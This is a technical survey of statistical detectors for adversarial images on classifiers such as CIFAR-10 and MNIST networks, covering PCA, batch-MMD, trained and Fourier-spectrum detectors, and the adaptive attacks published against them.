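# Detecting adversarial images by their statistical signatures: frequency, pixel-pattern and entropy detectors, and the attacks that evade them

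## Adversarial images and how a detector is judged

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a probability for each class in a fixed list. The alteration is usually too faint for a person to see. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an altered image x′ as adversarial if the network labels it differently from the original x, a human annotator gives both the same label, and the perceived distance between them for that human is within a set limit.

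Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with much stronger random noise. They also printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier. A detector is a test, separate from the classifier's answer, that flags an input as adversarial or passes it. One large family of detectors relies on a statistical signature, a measurable property that supposedly differs between adversarial and natural images.

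### Measuring the change

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, δ = x′ − x. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), researchers measure its size in three ways:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value: max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L0 is the number of pixels that change at all.

These measures can differ widely. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the format of the widely used test collection CIFAR-10, holds 3,072 values, three for each pixel. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L∞ of 0.03, an L2 of 1.74 and an L0 of 1,024. Turning one black pixel white gives nearly the same L2, 1.73, but an L∞ of 1 and an L0 of 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for all three measures and acknowledge that none matches human perception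 perfectly. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make under whichever measure is used. An L∞ budget of 8/255 is common for CIFAR-10.

### Five attacks

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss J(x, y), which is large when the network gives the true class y of an image x a low probability. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed and change the image to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇J, which gives the direction to change each pixel value and the rate at which the loss would rise.

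The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Every value moves up or down by exactly ε. One explanation for why such a crude step works starts with a single linear unit, which multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the results. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m, although each input moves by only about 3% of its range. The same ε produces a larger shift in a larger image because n is larger. On GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label, a step no bigger than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

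The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats the same step at a smaller size α and trims the result each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

The clipping pulls back any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range. They set α to one grey level out of 255, and for a budget of eight levels their rule gives ten steps. Because the gradient is recomputed at every step, the perturbation is finer than FGSM's and fools the classifier more often. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that starts from a random point inside the budget and replaces the clipping with a projection onto the set of allowed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and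 found that the final losses were similar. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

DeepFool asks how small a change will suffice. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a linear classifier f(x) = w · x + b that chooses between two classes by the sign of f. The boundary is the flat surface where f = 0, and the shortest way across runs at right angles to it:

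r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

A real network has curved boundaries, so DeepFool treats it as linear around the current image, takes the step that would reach the nearest boundary, and recalculates from there. It stops when the label changes, then overshoots by 2% to push the image past the boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's L2 size, compared with 12% for FGSM. On GoogLeNet, the figures were 0.19% and 4.7%. Part of this gap arises because FGSM works within an L∞ limit and isn't designed to minimize L2.

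Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change by numerical optimisation. In its usual L2 form it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here t is the wrong class the attacker wants, and the Z values are the network's raw class scores before it turns them into probabilities. With κ = 0, the term g has no further effect once class t has the highest score. A larger κ makes the search continue until t leads by that margin, so the attacker can choose how confident the error will be. The constant c controls how much weight the attack gives to success relative to keeping the change small. The attack tries 20 values of c, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each, to find the smallest that works. When Carlini and Wagner targeted the easiest wrong class for each CIFAR-10 image, the attack always succeeded, with an average L2 change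 of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. It was typically ten to a hundred times slower than most earlier attacks, but still finished within a few minutes per image.

DeepFool and C&W leave fainter traces because they stop when the label flips. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, even when a smaller change would flip the label, and BIM runs for enough steps to reach the edge of its budget. *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) tested a detector that uses only the frequencies in the image. Its AUC for separating adversarial images from natural ones was 99.7% for FGSM, 60.9% for DeepFool and 56.1% for C&W, where 50% is guessing. Fixed-budget attacks are also easier to optimize, according to *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021), because ordinary gradient descent can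 directly maximize the damage within the budget, while a search for the smallest change requires tuning a weight like c.

Researchers still test detectors on these old attacks. *FeatureLens* (2025) used FGSM, PGD and C&W, and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) included PGD and C&W among its five attack families.

### From correct answers to warnings

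The obvious defence against adversarial images is a classifier that labels them correctly. Researchers had proposed many such classifiers by 2017, but Carlini and Wagner (2017) judged in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that none had succeeded, and they describe the turn to detection as a response to that difficulty. The most durable alternative to detection is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images as well as natural ones. Mądry and colleagues used it to raise a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy against their strongest attacks to 46%, a real gain that still left most of the attacked images misclassified.

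A detector only has to refuse an adversarial image, not recover its correct label, and the owner can add one to a classifier already in use. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) make a similar case for detection, noting that adversarial training may protect only against the kinds of attack it used and may reduce accuracy on clean images. They trained a second network on attacked CIFAR-10 images to check an ordinary classifier's answers. The second network labelled 85.7% of clean test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary classifier. When the second network is used only as a detector, the more accurate classifier still supplies the labels. Attackers soon broke the first detectors, however, which weakened the hope that detection would also be easier than correct classification.

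One of the three signatures that recur in this work is frequency content. Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. A clear sky or a plain wall is almost all low frequency, while hair, gravel and camera noise are high frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine, and the discrete Fourier transform calculates how much of each it contains. Photographs hold most of their energy in the broad patterns, so a perturbation that jumps up and down from one pixel to the next should show among the fine ones. However, Harder and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial perturbations are not purely high-frequency.

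Detectors can also use the relations between neighbouring pixels. Two adjacent pixels usually show the same surface and have similar values, and many small independent changes disturb that similarity. Steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images by small pixel changes, has long relied on this effect. Adversarial changes closely resemble the changes that hide messages. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner could force any label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a classic place to hide a message.

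The remaining signature is entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result is in bits. Suppose a classifier with four classes returns the probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The 0.97 contributes 0.97 × 0.044, or about 0.04 bits, and each 0.01 contributes 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.07 bits, for a total of about 0.24. Four equal probabilities of 0.25 give 2 bits, the maximum for four classes. Prediction entropy is computed from the classifier's output probabilities, which are expected to be more spread out for an attacked image. Image entropy is computed with the same formula from the pixel values in an image or a region of it, so it needs no classifier.

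Prediction entropy can miss adversarial images because a network can be confident in its wrong labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at ε = 0.1, it got 87% of the images wrong and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Such an output is about as concentrated as the first one above. C&W with κ = 0 stops where two classes nearly tie, which raises entropy, but an attacker who knows that entropy matters can raise κ.

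### What the attacker knows

That last point depends on what the attacker knows, and a detection rate means little unless that is stated. Carlini and Wagner distinguished three attackers in their 2017 paper. The unaware attacker does not know that a detector exists and targets only the classifier. The fully informed attacker has both models, including their parameters, and searches for an image that fools both. This attack is white-box, because the attacker knows everything about the models, and adaptive, because the attacker designed it around the detector. The partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but not its parameters or exact training data. This attacker usually trains a substitute detector on similar data, attacks it with full knowledge, and tries the resulting images on the real one. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer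 between models.

The three cases are ordered by difficulty for the attacker. A detector that misses unaware attacks will miss the others, and one that withstands a fully informed attacker will withstand a partly informed one. Good results against unaware attacks therefore show only that the signature exists when the attacker had no reason to remove it. Many published results are of this kind. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (2026) reviews detection methods, including predictive entropy and frequency analysis, and reports that many of them remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

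### Rates, thresholds and rare attacks

A detector usually computes a score for each image and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of natural images it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so judging a detector requires both. One early detector caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it and tested it on their C&W attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of the adversarial images and flagged 28% of natural ones.

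Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, doesn't distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of adversarial and natural images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms scores 60%, and so does one that catches 95% of attacks but rejects three in four natural images. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, though many papers use a looser 5%.

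The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random natural one. Suppose three adversarial images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four natural ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The adversarial image scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and Bryniarski and colleagues used adaptive attacks to push several detectors below that.

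A detector in use runs at a single threshold, and it can perform poorly there even if its AUC is respectable. Under adaptive PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had an AUC of 79%, but it caught only 39% of the attacks with the threshold set for 5% false positives, and 22% with it set for 1%. Against an adaptive C&W-style L2 attack, the AUC was still 65%, but at the 5% setting the detector caught under 3% of the attacks, so it flagged adversarial images less often than natural ones.

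When attacks are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms even if its detection rate is high and its false-positive rate is low. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of natural images, and one image in 10,000 is an attack. In a million images, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 natural images, so only about one flag in 530 is correct.

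The usual test sets don't show this problem because half their images are adversarial. *FeatureLens* used 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 normal images for each attack, and *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) also tests on equal numbers, with a threshold set for 2% false positives. On such a set, 95% of the example detector's flags would be correct. At the rarer rate of attack, only about one flag in 210 would be correct, even if the detector's false positive rate were cut to 2% without losing any detections. That may be tolerable if a flag only leads to asking a user for another photograph, but less so if it stops a car. For half of all flags to be correct at that rate of attack, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one natural image in 10,500.

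## Principal components and raw pixels: the first detectors and the 2017 tests

The first statistical detectors appeared in 2016 and early 2017, and most worked directly on pixel values. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) built one that looks for patterns that rarely occur in natural images. They found these patterns with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of describing how a collection of images varies. The first component is the pattern that accounts for the most variation across the collection, and each later component accounts for the most of what remains while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. An image with n pixel values has n coefficients, one per component, which together describe it completely. In photographs, the early components are mostly broad areas of light and dark, and the late ones are fine patterns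 with very little natural variation.

### Whitening and the late components

The detector needs some preparation on natural training images. Hendrycks and Gimpel subtract the average image and compute the covariance matrix C, which records how each pair of pixel values varies together. They then factor it:

C = UΣUᵀ

The columns of U are the components, and the diagonal of Σ holds the variance along each one, from largest to smallest. For a new image x, centred in the same way, the detector computes

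z = Σ^(−1/2) Uᵀx

Multiplying by Uᵀ gives the coefficients, and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) divides each one by its standard deviation among natural images. This division, called whitening, puts the coefficients on the same scale, so a small change in a coefficient that normally varies little counts as much as a large change in one that varies a lot.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, each with a variance of 1 across the training images, and their correlation is 0.98. The first component is their sum divided by √2, with a variance of 1.98, and the second is their difference divided by √2, with a variance of 0.02. If an attacker raises both pixels by 0.1, the first coefficient changes by 0.14, a tenth of its standard deviation. If the attacker raises one and lowers the other by 0.1, the second coefficient also changes by 0.14, which is a full standard deviation for that coefficient.

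The detector scores an image by the variance among the late entries of z, and treats a high score as a sign that the image is adversarial. For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the entries from the 2,500th of 3,072 onwards. They started at the 700th of 784 for MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and at the 10,000th for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs.

They tested the score on FGSM images with a step of 10/255 and on images from an iterative attack with steps of 1/255. They kept only images for which the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong class a probability above 50%. The AUC was 100% on all three datasets for FGSM. For the iterative attack, it was 100% on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet.

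Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector, which few researchers did at the time. They wanted an adversarial image whose score v lay within one standard deviation σ of the average μ for clean images, so they added two penalties to the attack's loss:

−log(μ + σ − v) − log(v − μ + σ)

Each penalty grows without limit as v approaches one edge of the permitted band. With these penalties, the search found no adversarial MNIST digit, and on CIFAR-10 it failed for 92% of the images. Hendrycks and Gimpel still warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely, and they recommended combining several detectors.

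### The border pixels of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner re-tested this detector and nine others in 2017. For each MNIST test image, they used their C&W attack to find the nearest adversarial example, then compared the average size of each PCA coefficient in natural and adversarial images. Their result agreed with the original one. The two sets of images differed greatly in the late components but not in the early ones, and the detector caught the attack, which was not designed to evade it.

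They traced the cause to the borders of MNIST images. The makers of MNIST centred each digit in a larger frame, so most border pixels are zero in almost every image. The last 74 components consist mainly of these pixels and hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. A typical attack turns some border pixels slightly grey, and whitening magnifies this change by dividing it by a standard deviation close to zero. The detector was therefore mostly responding to the border, which probably explains why the scores of all FGSM images on MNIST in the 2016 paper were more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

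Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border. This seems to conflict with the earlier AUC of 92.8%, but the attacks used perturbations of different sizes. An FGSM step of 10/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of up to 2.2. In a related experiment by Hendrycks and Gimpel, with the same small steps as their iterative attack, the average was 0.43. C&W needs only about 0.17. Large perturbations probably do alter the late components of photographs, but the effect becomes too small to detect as the perturbations shrink.

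Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid it by changing only the first k components. Such a perturbation is a weighted sum of the first k columns of U:

δ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₖuₖ

Because the components are at right angles, δ contributes nothing to any coefficient after the k-th. If k is below 700, the entries that the MNIST detector examines and the resulting score are the same as for the original image, although clipping pixels to the valid range can change them slightly. The attacker only needs the classifier to be vulnerable to changes in the early components.

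Carlini and Wagner evaded the PCA detector by attacking a related defence, in which the classifier receives only the first K principal components. They trained 26 such classifiers on MNIST, with K from 9 to 784. The hardest to attack used 25 components and needed almost three times as much distortion as the version with all 784. However, these were simple fully connected networks, and even the best was easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network, the usual design for images. Restricting a convolutional network in the same way gave no extra robustness. Adversarial examples made by attacking a restricted classifier change only the first components, and the PCA detector missed them.

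Hendrycks and Gimpel's attempts at evasion therefore failed more because of their search method than because of the detector's strength. On MNIST, their penalties depended on a score that jumps by many orders of magnitude when a border pixel changes, which makes gradient descent very difficult. Restricting the perturbation in advance makes the penalties unnecessary.

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, anticipated this weakness in a similar detector. They applied PCA to the values inside a network trained on ImageNet and found that some adversarial images were five or ten standard deviations from the mean on the late components. A classifier built on those components was more than 99% accurate. They abandoned it because the late components hardly affect the network's output, so an informed attacker could easily erase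 the traces there. Their replacement used statistics from each convolutional layer in turn and reached about 91% accuracy on one ImageNet network. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it for smaller images and trained it on C&W examples, its first stage caught 56% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 40% of natural images. With all the stages combined, the false-positive rate was 98%.

### Comparing whole batches

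One image may carry too faint a trace to judge, but a hundred images together might not. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, compared a batch of suspect images with a batch of natural ones, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It depends on a kernel k(a, b), a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For natural images x and suspect images y,

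MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

If both batches come from the same source, images are as similar across the batches as within them, and the MMD is close to zero. To set a threshold, the test pools the two batches, then repeatedly splits the pool at random and recomputes the MMD. If the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones, the test classifies the batches as different, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

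On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues needed 50 images to detect FGSM reliably at ε = 0.275, and 100 to detect the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes only a few pixels. Even 500 images were not enough to detect an attack on decision trees that changed one pixel on average. The MMD also responds to harmless changes. Mirroring the digits raised it from 0.105 to 0.306, slightly more than an FGSM attack at ε = 0.07 did.

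The test failed when Carlini and Wagner tried it on their own attack. It found no difference on MNIST with 100 images, or on CIFAR-10 with all 10,000 test images. An adversarial image is far closer to its original than two different photographs are to each other, so their attack hardly changes the kernel values. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples.

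Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) later made such modifications in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. They reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 and gave three reasons for it. The kernel compared raw pixels, which is a poor way to measure similarity between photographs. Nobody had tuned its bandwidth, the distance at which similarity fades. The shuffling procedure also assumes that the images are independent, which is false if, for example, an attacker makes several adversarial versions of one photograph. Gao and colleagues applied the kernel to the classifier's internal features, tuned it for detection, and replaced the shuffling with a resampling method that allows for dependence. The revised test could tell adversarial batches from natural ones.

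The MMD test still needed fairly large batches. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, tested it against PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected 29% of batches of ten adversarial images and 83% of batches of fifty. MMD mainly detects a shift in the average, so Zhou and colleagues built a test that instead measures how widely a batch's features spread and how much each image's features scatter when random noise is added. This test detected every batch of ten. Against an adaptive attack that also minimised the test's own statistic, it detected 82% of batches of ten and nearly all batches of twenty.

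These results are much better than those of 2017, but the test gives only one verdict per batch, and most users want to know which images are adversarial. When 80% of the images in a batch of fifty were clean, the test flagged the batch only 35% of the time. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, only about one in 200 batches of that size contains any, and that batch almost always contains just one. Batch tests therefore suit a service that expects many adversarial images in quick succession.

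### Blurring the image

Li and Li also tried replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. The network's top five guesses almost never included the correct class for their set of adversarial ImageNet pictures. After blurring, they included it for 73.0% of the set, compared with 86.5% for unaltered images. Li and Li described the experiment as overly simplistic and offered it mainly as evidence that some perturbations are easy to cancel.

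The effect of averaging depends on the shape of the perturbation. If pixels move up and down by ε in a chessboard pattern, a 3 × 3 block has five changes in one direction and four in the other, so the average change is only ε/9, compared with ε if all nine pixels move up by ε.

When the C&W attack on MNIST did not account for the blur, blurring stopped 80% of the adversarial examples from fooling the classifier. An attacker who only raised the attack's confidence setting needed three times the distortion to get past the blur. But averaging over 3 × 3 blocks is the same operation as a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as the network's first layer, F′(x) = F(blur(x)), and attacked the combined network. The average distortion was no higher than for the network without the blur. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 with a different blur, Hendrycks and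 Gimpel had found that an attack that took the blur into account needed a modest 35% more L2 distortion.

### Networks trained to flag adversarial images

A defender can let a network find a statistic instead of choosing one by hand. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained a second network to sort raw images into natural and adversarial. This detector was at least 99% accurate against FGSM on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier itself an extra output class for adversarial images. On MNIST, the modified classifier detected over 99.7% of FGSM images and 84% of JSMA images, but accuracy on natural digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

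Gong and colleagues found that their detector often missed attacks that differed from those in its training data. After training on CIFAR-10 images attacked at ε = 0.03, it caught nearly all FGSM images at that strength or above, but only 0.3% at ε = 0.01. A detector trained on FGSM images also failed on JSMA images, and vice versa, although one trained on both worked on both. In a "second-round" attack, they altered the adversarial images again to fool the detector, and it caught them all. However, they used the same simple gradient-sign methods and did not search for an image that fooled both the classifier and the detector at once.

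Carlini and Wagner trained both designs on C&W examples to give them a better chance. On MNIST, the extra class then caught 98.5% of new C&W images and the separate detector was 98% accurate, so a trained network could detect a strong attack if the attacker didn't try to hide it. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of the attacks meant wrongly flagging 40% of natural images. Photographs vary far more than digits on a blank background, so a faint perturbation is harder to pick out.

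### Two networks in one function

To fool the separate detector as well as the classifier, Carlini and Wagner combined them. Let Z_F(x)ᵢ be the classifier's raw score for class i, out of N classes, and let Z_D(x) be the detector's raw score, which is positive when it flags the image. They defined a function G with N + 1 classes:

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)ᵢ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for i = N + 1

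The extra class stands for "adversarial". Suppose the classifier's scores for three classes are 2, 8 and 5. If Z_D is 0.5, the extra class scores 1.5 × 8 = 12, which is the highest score. If Z_D is −0.25, it scores 0.75 × 8 = 6, which is below the second class's 8. So G gives the classifier's answer when the detector passes the image, and "adversarial" otherwise. This requires the highest class score to be positive, but an attacker can guarantee that by adding the same constant to all the class scores, which leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged.

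An attacker can now run the ordinary C&W attack on G, with a real class t as the target. The attack minimises the gap between the highest rival score and the score of t. Once the gap is below zero, t has a higher score than every other real class, so the classifier gives the wrong label. t also has a higher score than the extra class, which is only possible if Z_D is negative, so the detector passes the image.

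The same gap determines what the search works on next. If t already has the highest score among the real classes but the detector still flags the image, the highest rival is the extra class, and the gap equals Z_D(x) · Z_F(x)ₜ. Reducing it mostly means lowering the detector's score. If another real class overtakes t in the process, that class can become the highest rival, and the search goes back to fooling the classifier.

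Carlini and Wagner chose this form because it keeps the loss on a steady scale. If the loss varied by several orders of magnitude, no value of the attack's constant c would work well. A similar combination failed at first against the dropout detector, the hardest of the ten to evade, so they designed a different loss for it. Bryniarski and colleagues later improved on joint attacks of this kind.

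On MNIST the attack on G succeeded every time. The average L2 change rose from 2.05 for the classifier alone to 2.31 with the detector, an increase of about 13%. The average was 2.26 for the version with the extra class built in, which needs no combined function. These changes are much smaller than those in the original tests' FGSM images, where moving all 784 pixels by 0.275 gives an L2 size of up to 7.7. On CIFAR-10 the extra distortion was under 5%.

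Attackers didn't need the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained one protected network on each half, and attacked the first. The resulting images fooled the second 98% of the time and needed only 4% more distortion than images transferred between two unprotected networks.

A detector that reads the classifier's internal layers forced the attacker to change images more, but the changes were still invisible. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) introduced this detector and tested it against a joint attack that weighs the classifier's gradient against the detector's. The original detector was not robust to that attack, but a version trained against it kept a detection accuracy above 70%. When Carlini and Wagner later attacked their own copy of the original detector through G, the average L2 change on CIFAR-10 rose by 34%, from 0.169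 to 0.227.

### Rules for testing a detector

Carlini and Wagner drew five recommendations from these failures, and noted that most of the papers they examined had followed none of them:

- Use a strong iterative attack, since most detectors that caught FGSM or JSMA failed against better ones.
- Show that a white-box attacker who knows about the detector cannot evade it.
- Report true-positive and false-positive rates, including the true-positive rate at 1% false positives.
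- Test on more than MNIST. A detector based on the density of training images around a new one was among the most effective on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it rated 80% of adversarial images as more typical than their originals.
- Release the code. Seven of the ten detectors had none available, even on request.

Recent papers generally follow the rules about testing with strong attacks and varied datasets. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) uses C&W and DeepFool as well as FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a newer attack, Diff-PGD, on ImageNet. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* uses three photographic datasets and includes AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks.

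Adaptive testing is less consistent. The response-profile study, Zhou and colleagues, and *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, all include attacks aimed at their own detectors. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* tests on the same data, on different data, and on an attack absent from training. The attacker doesn't respond to the detector in any of these tests, so a detector can do well in all three and still fail the way Gong's did.

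Papers also allow different false-positive rates, such as 2% in the sparse-autoencoder study and 5% in Zhou and colleagues' work. Vashagh and Razavi-Far come closest to the full list, with detector-aware attacks, three datasets, results at 1% false positives and public code. Their results also show that testing on only one dataset can hide most of a detector's weakness. The adaptive C&W-style attack almost always got past their detector on CIFAR-10 and did so 95% of the time on SVHN, but only 38% of the time on STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

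## SpectralDefense: a detector that reads the Fourier spectrum

Harder and colleagues built SpectralDefense in 2021 on the discrete Fourier transform. The transform describes every image with the same fixed set of waves, whereas the PCA detectors took their patterns from training images. Once trained, the simpler version of SpectralDefense needs only the image, not the classifier.

### Magnitude and phase

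For one colour channel X of N × N pixels, the transform computes N × N numbers called coefficients:

F(l, k) = Σₘ Σₙ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(lm + kn)/N), for l and k from 0 to N − 1

Here m and n are a pixel's row and column, and i is the square root of −1. Each coefficient is a complex number a + bi that describes one wave in the image, which completes l cycles down the image and k cycles across it. The magnitude, √(a² + b²), is the wave's strength, and the phase, the angle of the point (a, b), gives the position of its crests.

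Suppose a 4 × 4 image has four identical rows, each with the values 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. Nothing changes from top to bottom, so every coefficient with l above 0 is zero. The other four are:

- F(0, 0) = 4 × (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 7.6
- F(0, 1) = 4 × (0.7 − 0.6i − 0.3 + 0.3i) = 1.6 − 1.2i
- F(0, 2) = 4 × (0.7 − 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.3) = 0.4
- F(0, 3) = 4 × (0.7 + 0.6i − 0.3 − 0.3i) = 1.6 + 1.2i

F(0, 0) is the total brightness. F(0, 1) is one broad wave across the image, with a magnitude of 2 and a phase of −37°. F(0, 2) is a wave that alternates between light and dark at every pixel, the fastest change possible in a row of pixels. F(0, 3) has the same magnitude as F(0, 1), because on a grid of four columns a wave with three cycles has the same values as a wave with one cycle running the other way.

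Now suppose an attacker raises the first and third columns by 0.03 and lowers the other two by 0.03. Each pixel changes by only 3% of its range, but the magnitude of F(0, 2) more than doubles, from 0.4 to 0.88, and the other coefficients stay the same. Small changes to individual pixels can therefore add up to a large change at one frequency.

Shifting the whole picture one pixel to the right, with the last column wrapping round to the front, changes the phase of F(0, 1) by 90° but doesn't change any magnitude. This is why Harder and colleagues expected the spectrum to work better than the pixels. An attack changes different places in each image, but it may affect similar frequencies in all of them. Magnitudes contain no information about position, whereas the wavelets used in another detector keep some.

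### A weighted sum of 3,072 magnitudes

The simpler detector transforms each of the three colour channels separately and lists all the magnitudes in one row. A CIFAR-10 image gives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them (the paper misprints the total as 3,027). Logistic regression then turns the list into a probability that the image is adversarial:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂m₃₀₇₂ + b

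The m values are the magnitudes. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 for adversarial images and close to 0 for natural ones. Each frequency has one fixed weight, so the detector adds up the weighted magnitudes.

To get training data, Harder and colleagues attacked VGG-16, a convolutional network that labelled 83.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They attacked only the images it classified correctly, kept the altered images that fooled it, and paired each with its original. This gave about 8,000 pairs. They used 80% for training and validation and the rest for testing. FGSM, BIM and PGD had a perturbation budget of 0.03, close to 8/255. They trained a separate detector for each attack. Logistic regression was the most accurate of six simple classifiers compared on FGSM, at 98.1%, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reached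 97.8%.

The detector's AUC was 99.7% for FGSM, 97.9% for PGD and 97.8% for BIM. On a balanced test set, the false-positive rate can be calculated from the true-positive rate and precision, the share of flagged images that are adversarial. The detector caught 98.5% of FGSM images while flagging about 2% of natural ones, and 93.5% of BIM images while flagging about 6.5% of natural ones. It did little better than chance on C&W, catching 51% of those images while flagging about 42% of natural ones.

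Much of this gap probably comes from perturbation size. The squared magnitudes in the spectrum of an N × N image add up to N² times the sum of its squared pixel values, so a perturbation's L2 size determines the total strength of its spectrum. An FGSM perturbation of 0.03 at every pixel, spread evenly over all frequencies, would have a typical magnitude of 32 × 0.03, or about 0.96. The average C&W perturbation in Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 tests had an L2 size of 0.17, which gives a typical magnitude of about 0.1, small enough to be easily hidden by the differences between photographs.

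A detector trained on the phases of the image was almost useless, scoring between 50.5% and 52.8% for all five attacks, including FGSM. Phase depends on where objects and edges lie, so it takes almost any value across a set of photographs and probably still does after an attack.

### Spectra inside the network

To catch DeepFool and C&W, Harder and colleagues built a second version of SpectralDefense that uses the image classifier's feature maps. Each layer of a convolutional network outputs a stack of these grids, which record how strongly various patterns appear at each place in the image. The method takes the Fourier transform of the maps from six activation layers, every other one from the third onwards, and trains a separate classifier on the magnitudes or the phases.

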